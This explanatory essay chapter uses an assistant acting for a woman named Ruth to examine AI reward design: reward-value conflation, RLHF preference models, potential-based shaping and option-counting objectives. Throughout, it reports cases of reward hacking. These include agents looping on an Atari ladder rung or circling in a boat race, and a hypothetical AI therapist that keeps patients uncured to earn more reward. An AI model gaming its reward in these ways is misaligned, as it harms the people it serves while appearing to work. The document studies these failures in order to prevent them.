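An agent that aims at Ruth's welfare still has to learn how to promote it, and the events that matter most to her are rare. In the chain of ordinary months, scrimping and visits, the agent earns the 20 points for a visit only once in seventeen months on average. If it learns by trial and error, it may take a long time to learn what saving is for, so its developers may want to reward saving as well. Whether saving then becomes the goal depends on how they reward it and on how well the agent learns.

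### How small a mistake is enough

Marklund and colleagues, who devised the three-state chain, speak of *conflation* when a reward function gives a state credit for what it leads to, as if the state were good in itself. A proxy reward $\hat r$ conflates the true reward $r$ with the value $V$ if there are numbers $c > 0$, $k$ and $\beta$ such that

$$c\,\hat r(s) + k = (1-\beta)\, r(s) + \beta\, V(s), \qquad 0 < \beta \le 1.$$

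The *degree of conflation* is $\beta$. The proxy is almost the true reward when $\beta$ is near 0, and it is the value when $\beta$ is 1. The numbers $c$ and $k$ are there because multiplying every reward by the same positive number, or adding the same amount to each, doesn't change which policy is best.

In the general form of the chain, the visit is the *terminal goal*, with reward $M$, and scrimping is the *instrumental goal* that leads to it. Each attempt to leave the ordinary months succeeds with probability $\epsilon$. So far $M$ has been 20 and $\epsilon$ has been 1/15. Suppose Ruth's daughter now takes a more demanding job, and $\epsilon$ falls to 0.01. The circuit then takes $1/\epsilon + 2 = 102$ months on average and brings 19 points, or about 0.19 a month.

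To find the proxy, we need the values. If we set the value of an ordinary month at 0, scrimping now has a value of 100 × 0.1863 = 18.63, and the visit has a value of 20 − 0.19 = 19.81. With $c = 1$ and $k = 0$, the proxy rewards are

$$\hat r(\text{scrimping}) = -1 + 19.63\,\beta, \qquad \hat r(\text{visit}) = 20 - 0.19\,\beta.$$

An agent that keeps Ruth scrimping for ever collects the scrimping reward every month. One that takes her round the circuit collects each of these rewards once in 102 months. Scrimping for ever therefore scores better when

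$$-1 + 19.63\,\beta > \frac{19 + 19.44\,\beta}{102},$$

which holds once $\beta$ exceeds about 0.061.

| Degree of conflation | Proxy reward per month, scrimping for ever | Proxy reward per month, full circuit | True reward per month from the agent's best policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | −1 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| 5% | −0.02 | 0.20 | 0.19 |
| 6% | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.19 |
| 7% | 0.37 | 0.20 | −1 |
| 100% | 18.63 | 0.38 | −1 |

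No policy can average less than −1, so the agent goes directly from the best possible result to the worst. Developers who tested it at 6% would have found no fault in its behaviour. The mistake in the reward function is also modest. At the threshold, a month of scrimping scores about 0.2 under the proxy instead of −1, on a scale where a visit is worth 20.

Theorem 1 in Marklund and colleagues' paper generalises this. However small the degree of conflation, the agent ends up with an average of −1 if $M$ is large enough and $\epsilon$ small enough. When visits are extremely rare, the threshold degree of conflation is close to $1/M$, which is 5% for a visit worth 20 points and 0.5% for one worth 200. So the more the goal is worth compared with the points lost on the means, the smaller the degree of conflation that can defeat it.

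The theorem assumes that the agent finds the best policy for its proxy and that nobody interrupts it. A less capable learner would hardly be safer here, since it has to go through scrimping to reach a visit and may never get past it. The structure of the environment matters more than the learner's ability. Marklund and colleagues identify two properties that make an environment fragile: the agent cannot return often to states with high reward, and it can return often to states with high value but a reward well below average. If Ruth could start saving for a visit whenever she liked ($\epsilon = 1$), the circuit would take three months, and the agent would keep going round it even with complete conflation. With the original one-in-fifteen chance, the agent keeps going round only up to a conflation of nearly 13%.

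### How reward learning produces conflation

A developer might conflate reward and value by hand, but standard reward learning can do it without anyone's intending to. The usual method in RLHF assumes that the probability of a person choosing one record of behaviour, $h$, over another, $h'$, depends only on the rewards inside them:

$$P(h \text{ over } h') = \sigma\Big(\sum_{h} r - \sum_{h'} r\Big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}.$$

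But people look ahead when they choose, as when someone deciding between two cars considers how well each will age. In 2024, Marklund and Van Roy proposed a model in which the person also adds the value $V$ of the state where each record ends.

Suppose Ruth compares two records that both start in an ordinary month, one leading to scrimping and the other to another ordinary month. She prefers scrimping because she expects the visit to follow, and in the look-ahead model her choice depends on a difference of 18.63 points between the two records. The usual method has no term for the future, so it can explain her choices only by assigning scrimping itself a reward 18.63 points higher than an ordinary month.

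Theorem 2 states this in general. If each comparison covers a single step from a shared starting state, the comparisons link all the states directly or through one another, and the data are unlimited, then the learned reward equals the value plus a constant, so the conflation is complete. Theorem 3 applies this to the chain. An agent trained on the learned reward averages −1 whenever

$$M > \frac{1+\epsilon+\epsilon^2}{1-\epsilon^2}.$$

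With $\epsilon = 0.01$, the right-hand side is about 1.01, so the agent would keep Ruth scrimping for almost any visit worth more to her than what she gives up during the month of saving.

Ruth knows what she likes, forecasts correctly and chooses sensibly. The error comes from the method's assumption about what her choices mean, so better-informed raters would not remove it. Longer records include more of the actual rewards, so the method recovers some blend of reward and value. Marklund and colleagues expect severe misalignment in that case too, but their proof covers only single steps.

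Marklund and colleagues illustrate the problem with agents that Ibarz and colleagues trained on Atari games in 2018, using reward functions learned from people. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the player has to use a ladder to get a key and complete the level, which ends the game. The agent climbed to the top rung and stayed there. It could reach the rung repeatedly, while finishing would have stopped any further reward. In *Private Eye*, the agent moved left and right below a window where a suspect was hiding. Sometimes it jumped and missed, which suggests that the learned function also rewarded nearly catching him. Marklund and colleagues treat rewarding near misses as a separate fault.

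Their hypothetical case of an AI therapist is closer to Ruth's situation. Patients with obsessive compulsive disorder often learn to resist a compulsion for a minute, then for increasingly long periods. A program whose reward comes from comparisons of therapists' transcripts may earn some reward each time a patient holds out briefly. A cured patient leaves and brings no more reward, so the program earns the most by repeating the short exercises indefinitely. A responsible provider would notice and correct this, but the program might then settle on another intermediate step that also needs correcting.

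These examples are only suggestive. The theorems about the agent's behaviour apply only to the three-state chain, and Marklund and colleagues leave a more general result to later work. They also think their definition is probably too strict for real cases, where a learned reward is unlikely to be an exact blend of reward and value. The 6% threshold describes how sensitive one environment is. Nobody has measured $\beta$ for Ruth's agent or any other assistant, so we don't know how often such failures occur.

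### Paying for changes instead of levels

Developers met this problem long before anyone called it conflation. Adding rewards to encourage progress is known as *reward shaping*, and *Bootstrapped Reward Shaping* (2025) reports that early attempts changed the optimal policy in unpredictable and harmful ways. In 1998, Randløv and Alstrøm trained a program to steer a bicycle towards a goal and rewarded it for getting closer. It learned to circle the goal at varying distances, collecting reward each time it approached. In a boat race that Amodei and Clark described in 2016, the agent earned points for hitting targets along the course, so it drove in circles hitting the same ones and never finished the lap.

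The bicycle's rider gained by approaching and lost nothing by moving away again. Ng, Harada and Russell solved this in 1999 with *potential-based shaping*, which charges for every step back. As Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, sets out the method, the developer gives each state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, its *potential*. When the agent moves from $s$ to $s'$, it receives an extra

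$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s),$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. Adding up the extra payments from a starting state $s_0$ shows why they are harmless:

$$\big[\gamma\Phi(s_1) - \Phi(s_0)\big] + \gamma\big[\gamma\Phi(s_2) - \Phi(s_1)\big] + \dots = -\Phi(s_0).$$

Every potential after the first is added once and subtracted once, so it cancels out. The agent's total reward therefore changes by the same amount whatever it does, and the policy that was best before is still best. If the developer's potentials are wrong, they can mislead the agent for a while, but they don't change what it should eventually learn to do.

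The chain uses average reward without discounting, so $\gamma$ is 1 and the extra reward is the change in potential. Suppose the developers use the values calculated above as potentials.

| Step | True reward | Extra payment | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary month to ordinary month | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ordinary month to scrimping | 0 | +18.6 | 18.6 |
| Scrimping to more scrimping | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| Scrimping to visit | −1 | +1.2 | 0.2 |
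| Visit to ordinary month | 20 | −19.8 | 0.2 |

Over a full circuit, the extra points add up to zero, and the agent still gets 19 points in 102 months. If it holds Ruth at the scrimping stage, it gets 18.6 points once and then loses a point every month, so its average falls to −1. Under complete conflation, the agent also got 18.6 points for scrimping, but it got them every month, which ruined the result.

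Shaping also shortens the wait for feedback. With these potentials, trying to start a trip in an ordinary month gives, on average, 0.01 × 18.6, or about 0.19 points. Booking the visit and returning from it give the same amount. Not trying gives 0, and prolonging the saving gives −1. An agent that looked only one step ahead would therefore act correctly throughout.

That convenience depends on having the right potentials, which here meant already knowing the best policy. Marklund and colleagues report a related 2024 finding by Knox and colleagues, who studied a reward that measures how far each action falls short of the best one. The exact reward preserves the best policies, but agents trained on approximations of it did poorly in a set of test environments. An approximation learned from data need not be a difference of potentials, so its errors may not cancel when the agent returns to the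 state where it started.

Many learning programs keep *Q-values*, which are estimates of the total future reward after taking a given action in a given state. Wiewiora proves that a program with shaping rewards changes its Q-values exactly as a program without them would, if the second program started with $\Phi$ already added to its Q-values and both had the same experiences. Under nearly all the usual ways of choosing actions, the two also behave identically. Shaping therefore gives the agent a first guess about value. If that guess puts a high value on savings and no trip ever follows, experience will correct it. Experience won't correct an agent with a conflated reward in this way, because the agent is receiving the reward its developers specified.

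The guarantee covers the policy that is best under the reward, which a learner may take a very long time to find. Wiewiora warns that if the initial estimates are too low, the time a program needs to reach the goal even once may grow exponentially with the size of the problem. Optimistic estimates avoid this in deterministic environments. According to *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, studies that reported faster learning with potential-based rewards mostly used grid worlds and other small systems, while most successes in robotics relied on simpler supplementary rewards without the guarantee.

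Potential-based shaping would reward Ruth's agent for each pound it adds to her savings and penalise it for each pound it spends. If the developers rewarded only changes in her savings and not visits, the rewards and penalties would cancel whenever her savings returned to their starting level, and the agent would have no reason to prefer visits to doing nothing. Rewarding a means in this way can guide an agent towards a goal, but someone still has to put the goal into the reward.

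The rewards for changes in potential must also either continue indefinitely or be adjusted when scoring ends. Without discounting, a year's rewards add up to the final potential minus the initial potential. An agent whose scoring ends on 31 December would have an incentive to maximize Ruth's money on that day, even if that meant delaying her Christmas visit. The developers could prevent this by subtracting the final potential from the score.

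### Tastes for intermediate things

Shaping always preserves the best policy, but a limited agent may be unable to reach that policy. Rewarding a means in a way that changes the best policy can therefore improve how such an agent performs, even though the same reward would mislead a perfect agent.

Salge and colleagues point out that an animal burned by fire feels pain and moves away without working out how the injury affects its chance of survival. Natural selection favours traits that lead to surviving descendants, yet people want food, comfort and company for their own sake. Samuelson and Swinkels (2006), in *Information, evolution and utility*, ask why people don't want only descendants and work out the rest. They show that wanting only descendants would be best for someone who perfectly understood the causes and probabilities in her world. People lack that understanding, so it is useful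 for them to want intermediate things such as food and comfort too.

In their model, a creature can accept or refuse an option, such as food that a rival is guarding. It survives to reproduce with probability $p$ if it accepts and $q$ if it refuses. It receives an imperfect signal about each probability and turns both signals into estimates by the same rule, even if one is far more reliable than the other. Survival is worth 1 to the creature and failure 0, and eating brings an extra utility $y$. If $\delta$ is the creature's estimate of $p - q$, it eats when $y + \delta > 0$. The best taste for food satisfies

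$$\mathbb{E}\,[\,p - q \mid \delta = -y\,] = 0.$$

The creature should be undecided exactly when eating and refusing are actually equally good on average. If it already judges such cases correctly, the best $y$ is zero.

In one of their examples, $p$ is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and the creature sees it exactly. The chance of surviving without the food, $q$, is always one third, but the creature's signal about it is a random number between 0 and 1, which it treats as the true chance. It therefore turns down good food whenever that number is high. The best taste for food is $y = 1/3$. The table gives the resulting survival rates, including those of a creature that knows $q$ is one third.

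| What the creature knows about refusing | Taste for food | Chance of survival |
|---|---|---|
| Only the random signal | None | 50.0% |
| Only the random signal | 1/3 | 52.5% |
| Only the random signal | 1 or more, so it always eats | 50.0% |
| The true probability | None | 55.6% |
| The true probability | 1/3 | 50.0% |

A taste of the right strength recovers a little under half of what the creature loses through ignorance, but too strong a taste eliminates the gain. The last row matters most for agent designers because it shows a creature that already understands its situation. This creature gains nothing from the taste, which makes it eat no matter how dangerous the food is, so it does worse than an ignorant creature with the same taste. A bonus that helped an early version of Ruth's agent could similarly hold back a more capable successor.

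A bonus for a means should correct only the agent's errors about its value, so a valuable means may need little or no bonus. Samuelson and Swinkels argue that people don't need an evolved taste for courtship if they already like sex and know what leads to it. Only errors in close decisions matter, so an agent that overrates an action on average may still need a push towards it if it underrates the action when the choice is nearly even. When the agent's information is almost worthless, the best taste can become overwhelming, which Samuelson and Swinkels suggest is why nobody can go more than a few seconds without blinking, however good the reason.

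A single bonus also has to work in situations where the agent makes different mistakes. A hunter may judge the danger of a particular trip quite well but the chance of famine next year poorly. He will go on trips he rightly thinks too risky if his taste for meat is strong, and pass up meat already in front of him if it is weak. Samuelson and Swinkels think this explains why food on the table tempts people more than the same food in the pantry. Ruth's agent might likewise underestimate how often boilers break down but judge correctly what a visit is worth to her. A general reward for savings would correct its neglect of the boiler but also make it too reluctant to pay for the visit.

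How strongly to reward a means also depends on the environment. In a simulation of evolving creatures, *Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action* (2024) found that scarcer food and occasional changes in its location led to smaller rewards for movement, and that rewards for less important foods were less stable than those for normal food. Tastes can persist after the environment they suited has changed. Samuelson and Swinkels cite people who struggle not to overeat now that food is abundant, although they know a good deal about diet and health. For them, what selection favored as a means has become an end. A developer who gives an agent a fixed reward for savings takes the same risk, and Ruth would be the one harmed.

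### Searching for the best reward

Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, turned this reasoning into a design problem. They distinguish fitness, the measure by which a designer judges an agent, from the reward the agent learns from. For a given learning program and range of environments, the *optimal reward function* is the one that leads to the highest expected fitness, whether or not it resembles the fitness measure.

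Singh and colleagues tested the idea on a grid of 36 squares divided by barriers. Food was always available in one corner and water in another, but the corners varied from one environment to the next. An agent gained one point of fitness for each step on which it was not hungry, and a meal satisfied it for only one step. Drinking added no fitness itself, but a thirsty agent couldn't eat. A drink kept thirst away for ten steps on average. Each agent learned by trial and error over a lifetime of 75,000 steps. They tried 3,240 reward functions, which could depend only on whether the agent was hungry and whether it was thirsty.

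Many of these reward functions did better than any based on fitness alone. The best gave 1.0 or 0.5 for not being hungry, −0.01 for being hungry but not thirsty, and −0.05 for being both. The penalty for thirst while hungry was only 0.04, but every reward function that beat the fitness-based ones had a penalty like this. Only a narrow range of penalty sizes worked. Agents with too strong a reward for not being thirsty drank far more often and ate less.

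The results of this experiment and the three-state chain are compatible, though they look opposed. Under the experiment's best reward function, an agent that sat by the water would still lose a little reward at every step until it ate. In the chain, the conflated reward made scrimping yield more reward than the whole circuit, but the developers could have raised the reward for scrimping from −1 to nearly 0.2 without changing the best policy. A small bonus for a means can speed up learning as long as staying with the means never yields more reward than going on to the goal.

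The benefit also depends on the kind of learner. The agents began with estimates close to zero and no knowledge of where anything was. Singh and colleagues suggest that the simplest fitness-based reward, which was positive when the agent was not hungry and zero otherwise, did badly because it could not use negative rewards. A slightly negative reward makes what the agent has just tried look worse than what it hasn't tried, which encourages it to explore. With enough time and exploration, their learning method finds the best policy for any reward it is given, so the thirst penalty helps an agent with little time to learn.

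Sorg, Singh and Lewis, in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, treat the choice of an agent's goals as part of designing it, and claim that well-chosen internal rewards can improve how a limited agent performs by the designer's standard. If an agent's limits change, the best reward may change too. Sorg, Lewis and Singh (2010), in *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent*, therefore developed a method that uses the agent's experience to adjust its reward during its lifetime. Such a method could in principle reduce the savings bonus for Ruth's agent as it learned what the savings were for.

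But searching for the best reward requires a way to score the results. Singh and colleagues could simulate thousands of lifetimes and count the steps on which each agent was not hungry. Ruth has only one life, and no program can measure how well it is going. Her agent's developers could test different bonuses on simulated clients, but to tell a helpful bonus from a harmful one, they would first have to decide what makes a simulated client's life go well.

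## When a rule that looks only at means is dominated

Developers who would rather not decide what makes a client's life go well could give their agent a *means-based rule*, which ranks outcomes only by the money or options they leave people, without considering what anyone wants. Even if the agent learns perfectly and its reward is free of conflation, such a rule may rank one outcome above another that would be better for the people concerned, whatever they turn out to want.

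### Eight poor meals and one excellent one

Suppose Ruth's agent has to book a restaurant for her, and only two have a free table. One serves eight poor dishes, and the other serves a single excellent one. The agent doesn't know whether Ruth will care most about flavour, her health or eating something light, so for each possibility it estimates how good the best dish at each restaurant would be for her.

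| What Ruth might care about most | Best of the eight poor dishes | The excellent dish |
|---|---|---|
| Flavour | 3 | 9 |
| Her health | 4 | 8 |
| Eating something light | 2 | 7 |

The excellent dish is better in every row, so booking the restaurant that serves it dominates booking the other one. But a choice among eight dishes carries $\log_2 8 = 3$ bits, while a single dish gives $\log_2 1 = 0$. An agent that maximises the number of options therefore books the restaurant with eight poor dishes. Learning more about Ruth's tastes wouldn't change its choice, nor would improving the single dish, because the agent only counts dishes.

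The example assumes that Ruth doesn't value choosing for its own sake. If she does, that benefit is part of her welfare and belongs in the table. The eight dishes might then be better for her if she loves deciding and cares little about food, but the developers would be consulting her welfare, not only her means.

Mixing the two kinds of score doesn't remove the problem. Suppose the developers add $w$ points for every bit to the average of the three rows, which is 3 for the poor dishes and 8 for the excellent one. The agent books the right restaurant as long as $w$ is below 5/3. But with $w$ at 0.5, the eight poor dishes earn a bonus of 1.5 points, so they would still beat a single dish that was only one point better in every row. A smaller weight makes such mistakes rarer and less serious, but any weight above zero allows some.

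### Why anyone would count options

Counting looks crude, but it follows from assumptions that seem reasonable one at a time. Pattanaik and Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, asked how to rank menus by the freedom they offer. They proposed three axioms:

- **Indifference between no-choice situations.** All menus with only one option offer the same freedom.
- **Strict monotonicity.** A menu with two options offers more freedom than a menu with just one of them.
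- **Independence.** Adding the same new option to two menus doesn't change how they rank against each other.

If the ranking is also transitive, meaning that a menu ranked above a second one also ranks above everything below the second, these axioms require ranking menus by their number of dishes. Soup alone ties with lamb alone, so adding pie to both shows that soup and pie tie with lamb and pie. Swapping one dish at a time in this way shows that all menus with the same number of dishes tie. Soup and pie also rank above soup alone, and adding the same further dishes to both shows that a menu always ranks above one that is a dish shorter.

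The problem with Ruth's restaurants arises even without independence. Two poor dishes rank above one poor dish, which ties with one excellent dish, so by transitivity two poor dishes rank above the excellent one. Anyone who finds that unacceptable has to give up transitivity or one of the first two axioms.

The assumption usually blamed is indifference between no-choice situations. It is defensible as a claim about freedom, because a diner offered one dish has no choice, however good the dish is. Pattanaik and Xu were ranking menus by freedom and did not claim that longer menus are better for people overall. They also called counting options "naive". The problem arises when a developer uses a measure of how much choice someone has as the objective of an agent that acts for her.

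A weakness of independence is that it ignores how similar the options are. A menu with only salmon ties with a menu with only lamb. If both restaurants add salmon in a different sauce, independence requires the menus to tie again, though one now offers salmon and lamb while the other offers two salmon dishes. Economists have proposed ranking menus by the range of their options instead, but this can conflict with ranking them by number, since a short menu can be more varied than a long one. Others have argued that a measure of freedom should depend on what people might prefer, so that a dish nobody would reasonably order adds nothing.

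### Averaging over what a person might want

Foster (2010), in *Freedom, Opportunity and Wellbeing*, sorts these rankings by how many preferences they use. A ranking that uses no preferences counts options. A ranking that uses one preference compares menus by their best option, and the other options add no value. For several possible preferences, Foster proposes *effective freedom*. One menu offers at least as much effective freedom as another if, under every preference considered, its best option is at least as good as the other's. By this test, the restaurant with the excellent dish ranks higher even though the three tastes differ.

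Effective freedom never selects a dominated menu, but it leaves many pairs unranked. If one restaurant is better for flavour and the other is better for Ruth's health, it ranks neither above the other, yet the agent still has to book something. Averaging over the possible goals ranks every pair, and it gives the same ranking as effective freedom wherever effective freedom ranks one menu strictly higher.

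The following argument for this is not taken from a published work, though it is short and elementary. Let $v_g(A)$ be the value of the best option in menu $A$ to someone with goal $g$. Give every goal a weight $w_g > 0$ and rank menus by

$$W(A) = \sum_g w_g\, v_g(A).$$

Suppose menu $B$ dominates menu $A$, so that $v_g(B) \ge v_g(A)$ for every goal and $v_h(B) > v_h(A)$ for some goal $h$. Then

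$$W(B) - W(A) = \sum_g w_g\,[v_g(B) - v_g(A)] \;\ge\; w_h\,[v_h(B) - v_h(A)] \;>\; 0.$$

The average therefore ranks $B$ above $A$, and an agent that maximises it can never choose a menu that another available menu dominates. The weights needn't be accurate, because any positive weights on the three tastes would send Ruth to the restaurant with the excellent dish. Wrong weights can still lead the agent to book a restaurant that doesn't suit her taste, but one of the other tastes considered would then justify the booking.

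The result doesn't protect a goal with zero weight, because the agent could ignore an improvement for that goal. When there are infinitely many goals, an improvement for only one of them may not change the average, so the menu has to be better for a set of goals with positive probability. Above all, the result covers only the goals in the average. If Ruth cares about something the developers left out, the agent can still choose the menu that is worse for her.

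The economist David Kreps proved a companion result in 1979, in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*. He considered someone who chooses a menu today and an option from it later. Suppose she can rank all menus consistently and never considers a menu worse because options were added. Suppose also that if adding certain options to a menu is worthless to her, adding them to any larger menu that contains it is worthless too. Kreps showed that she then ranks menus as if she had a list of possible future tastes and added up the value of the best option under each. The form $W(A)$ therefore follows from these conditions and is not just a convenient choice for a designer.

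His theorem doesn't establish that the tastes on the list are realistic. Ranking menus by the number of dishes also meets all his conditions. Suppose there is one imaginary diner for each dish, who gives that dish a value of 1 and every other dish 0. Each dish on a menu satisfies one diner, so the sum of the diners' best values equals the number of dishes. *Notes on Effective Freedom* (Foster, 1993) makes the same connection, where one collection of preferences leads to counting and another leads to ranking by the best option alone.

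So although counting is undominated across these imaginary diners, it is dominated across the tastes Ruth might plausibly have. Eight of the nine diners go hungry unless they get one particular poor dish. The mistake is to give those eight as much weight as the ninth, and a developer can correct it only by making some judgement about what people are like.

### Which measures pass

POWER, the average over many goals of how well each could be achieved, has the form $W(A)$ and so passes the test for the goals it averages over. But if every dish has an independent random reward, the set of eight poor dishes has a POWER of 8/9 and the excellent dish has 1/2, because the average includes many goals on which some poor dish is better than the excellent one. If it included only the three rows of the table, POWER would favour the excellent dish.

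Heitzig and Potham require a person's power to rise whenever she becomes more likely to attain any of her possible goals. Their formula applies an exponent to each capability before adding them, but the argument above works for any score that rises with each term. The requirement applies to her actual chances of success, allowing for mistakes, so a choice of a hundred flats can still rank below a choice of nineteen. The result again depends on the list of goals. The poor restaurant gives a diner three bits of power if each dish is a separate goal, but it may give her fewer than the other restaurant if the goals are to eat something tasty, something healthy and something light.

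Gaining an option can raise a person's empowerment in bits and can't lower it, but sometimes her situation improves and her empowerment stays the same. Suppose one train takes Ruth to York 90% of the time, another takes her to London 90% of the time, and engineering works divert each to the coast the other 10%. Her empowerment is 0.9 bits. Now add a third train that goes to York 35% of the time, London 35% and the coast 30%. Ruth's best chance of reaching the coast has tripled from 10% to 30%, and no other goal has become harder to reach. Yet her empowerment is still 0.9 bits, because the most informative way of choosing among the trains never uses the third. An agent that maximised her empowerment would have no reason to tell her about that train.

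Effective empowerment, which measures how Ruth actually acts, can fall when her menu improves. If she finds the eight poor dishes equally bad and orders at random, her order carries three bits of information about what she will eat. If the restaurant adds the excellent dish and she always orders it, her order carries none, even though the longer menu is at least as good for any taste and much better for hers.

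A bank balance doesn't depend on what its owner wants. Ranking options by bank balance is safe where the conditions of Fisher's separation theorem hold. Elsewhere, the balance can rise while Ruth ends up worse off whichever plausible goals she has, as when her agent replaces a close friend with a tenant who pays slightly more.

### When everyone would prefer something else

So far the agent hasn't known what its one principal wants. Many rules for groups face a harsher test of whether they can pick an outcome that everyone likes less than an alternative, even when people's wishes are settled. Such a choice violates the *Pareto principle*, which in its weak form states that one outcome is better than another if everyone strictly prefers it.

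Kaplow and Shavell (2001), in *Any Non-welfarist Method of Policy Assessment Violates the Pareto Principle*, consider a wide class of rules that assign a number to each complete description of the world. The number has to change continuously with the amount of at least one good that everyone likes, so that a tiny increase in that good changes the number only slightly. They prove that if such a rule depends on anything besides people's welfare, it must violate the Pareto principle by giving some outcome a higher number than another outcome that everyone prefers.

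A case with two people and two goods shows how the proof works. Ruth and her neighbour Tom are to share four days of travel and four concert tickets. A day of travel is worth 2 points of welfare to Ruth and a ticket is worth 1. For Tom the values are reversed. The agent that divides the goods doesn't consult these values. It gives a person with $t$ days and $c$ tickets a score of

$$\log_2\,[(1+t)(1+c)],$$

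which, for whole numbers, is the number of combinations of travel and concerts open to that person, in bits. It then adds the two scores.

1. Because the rule depends on more than welfare, there must be two outcomes that are equally good for everyone but have different scores. Giving each person two days and two tickets is one. Giving Ruth three days and Tom three tickets, and leaving the rest unused, is the other. Both people have 6 points of welfare either way, but the even split has the higher score.
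2. Take the outcome with the lower score and give everyone a little more of a good they all like. Ruth and Tom can each have half of the unused day. Both are now better off than under the even split.
3. Because the rule is continuous, a small enough addition can't raise the score by enough to close the gap. Half a day each raises it from 4 to 4.75, still well below the even split.
4. The rule therefore ranks the even split above an outcome that both people strictly prefer.

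| Ruth's share | Tom's share | Ruth's welfare | Tom's welfare | Total score in bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 days, 2 tickets | 2 days, 2 tickets | 6 | 6 | 6.34 |
| 3 days | 3 tickets | 6 | 6 | 4.00 |
| 3½ days | ½ day, 3 tickets | 7 | 6.5 | 4.75 |
| 4 days | 4 tickets | 8 | 8 | 4.64 |

In this example, the even split scores higher than the last row, even though the last row hands out everything and is best for both people. The agent can therefore go wrong without a carefully chosen small addition. Combining the two scores differently wouldn't help, because each person's own score is higher under the even split. Heitzig and Potham's group measure depends only on each person's power and rises with it, so it would also be higher for the even split if every combination of days and tickets counted as a possible goal.

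This is consistent with the averaging argument. The even split is better for a version of Ruth who wants two days away and two concerts, and the score covers that goal. But the actual Ruth prefers to travel, and Tom prefers concerts. A score averaged over many goals protects people against losing on all of those goals at once, but two people whose goals are known can still both lose on the goals they have.

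Ruth and Tom could undo the loss themselves by trading her two tickets for his two days, which would give them the outcome in the last row. This is one reason to prefer means that people can exchange. The loss remains if they can't trade because the tickets are in their names, or because the agent has given each of them something non-transferable, such as a vote.

The theorem's proof works for any account of welfare on which everyone's welfare increases with some divisible good, whether the account is based on pleasure, informed preferences or an objective list. It also works for one person. In their reply to critics, Kaplow and Shavell (2004) say that the Pareto principle conflicts with the view that social decisions should focus on people's capabilities instead of their utilities. A defender of capabilities can accept the proof and reject the principle, on the grounds that people who have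 adapted to deprivation may unanimously prefer the wrong thing. This argument is most convincing when "utility" means what people currently say they want, and harder to make when it already means how well their lives go.

### More of everything

Someone who favours resources might instead adopt a weaker rule that doesn't try to score every bundle. It would apply only when one person has more of every good than another, and it would count equalising their shares as an improvement. Fleurbaey and Trannoy show that such rules also conflict severely with the Pareto principle once people's preferences differ. The conflict arises for Ruth and Tom if they have the same tastes as before and a larger supply of goods.

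| Allocation | Ruth's days and tickets | Tom's days and tickets | Ruth's welfare | Tom's welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 and 16 | 0 and 12 | 32 | 24 |
| B | 4 and 14 | 4 and 14 | 22 | 32 |
| C | 11 and 1 | 15 and 9 | 23 | 33 |
| D | 13 and 5 | 13 and 5 | 31 | 23 |

In A, Ruth has more of both goods than Tom, so moving to B, which divides the same goods equally, counts as an improvement. Both people gain by moving from B to C. In C, Tom has more of both goods, so moving to the equal division in D also counts as an improvement. Both gain again by moving from D to A, where they started. All four steps can't be improvements in a consistent ranking, so anyone who wants a consistent ranking has to reject either an equal division or a change that both people want.

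Fleurbaey (2006), in *Social choice and the indexing dilemma*, argues that we can save part of the idea that a person with more of everything is better off. He does this with the fairness approach in economics, which uses people's own rankings of goods to compare their shares but doesn't measure how satisfied they are. An agent could follow this approach without estimating anyone's happiness, but it would have to learn that Ruth prefers travel and Tom prefers concerts, information that a purely means-based rule leaves out.

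### Rules that escape the theorem

Fleurbaey, Tungodden and Chang (2003), in a comment on the 2001 paper, accept the proof but argue that it doesn't apply to every rule that uses information besides welfare. Social choice theorists usually take *welfarism* to combine two requirements. The first is that within any one society, with its people's utilities fixed, decisions depend only on those utilities. The second is that the way of combining utilities is the same in every society. The proof establishes the first, but establishing the second takes further assumptions. Nebel (2024), in *A choice-functional characterization of welfarism*, calls the two requirements profile-dependent and profile-independent welfarism.

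The gap allows, for example, a company's agent that gives Ruth's and Tom's welfare equal weight when they share a subscription, but gives Ruth's twice the weight when she alone pays. Who pays isn't a fact about welfare, yet in each case the agent maximises a sum that rises with both people's welfare, so it never picks an outcome they both like less. Kaplow and Shavell agree, but reply that this is irrelevant to the principles they were criticising, such as making the punishment fit the crime, which use information besides welfare to compare outcomes within a single society. Means-based rules do the same. The agent with the travel days and tickets, for example, ranked outcomes for one fixed pair of people by how many combinations each outcome left them. The reply therefore succeeds on this point, and the comment offers no defence of ranking by means.

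Chang (2000), in *The Possibility of a Fair Paretian*, challenges the assumptions more directly. Without continuity, a developer could rank outcomes by welfare and use options only to break ties. The agent would then choose the even split rather than giving Ruth three days and Tom three tickets, because the welfare is equal and the even split leaves more options. It would switch if the alternative made either person at all better off without making the other worse off. Such a rule respects the Pareto principle, but options matter only when two outcomes are exactly equal in welfare, which will almost never happen.

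Chang also describes a rule that gives other considerations much more influence. It starts from the available outcome that is best by some independent standard, such as fairness. People are entitled to that outcome, but they can waive the entitlement if everyone prefers something else. An agent applying this rule to means would start from the even split and move to four days for Ruth and four tickets for Tom, because both would agree. If only one of them wanted to move, the agent would keep the even split, however much that person would gain from moving.

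The drawback is that the ranking of two outcomes can depend on what else is available. Chang illustrates this with Amartya Sen's example of a book that one man, P, would rather not read and another, L, would like to. P has a right not to read it, so nobody reading the book ranks above P reading it. But if L can read the book himself, that becomes the outcome the rule entitles people to. P may dislike the idea so much that he would rather read the book in L's place, and L may be happy with that. P reading it then ranks above nobody reading it, although those two outcomes are unchanged.

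Kaplow and Shavell consider this dependence absurd. They also object that under Chang's rule a tiny saving in administrative costs can outweigh any amount of unfairness. Chang answers that this happens only when everyone would accept the saving, and that people should be able to give up a right they hold. This answer is persuasive for an agent serving particular people. If Ruth and Tom both want an uneven split of the travel and the tickets, it is hard to see whom the agent would serve by insisting on an even one.

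A developer could also drop transitivity. Nebel stresses that even within one society, the step from the Pareto principle to welfarism relies on transitivity. An agent might follow any unanimous preference between two outcomes and otherwise choose by comparing people's means. It would never make a dominated choice between two outcomes, but it could cycle from A to D and back indefinitely, perhaps charging Ruth and Tom for each exchange.

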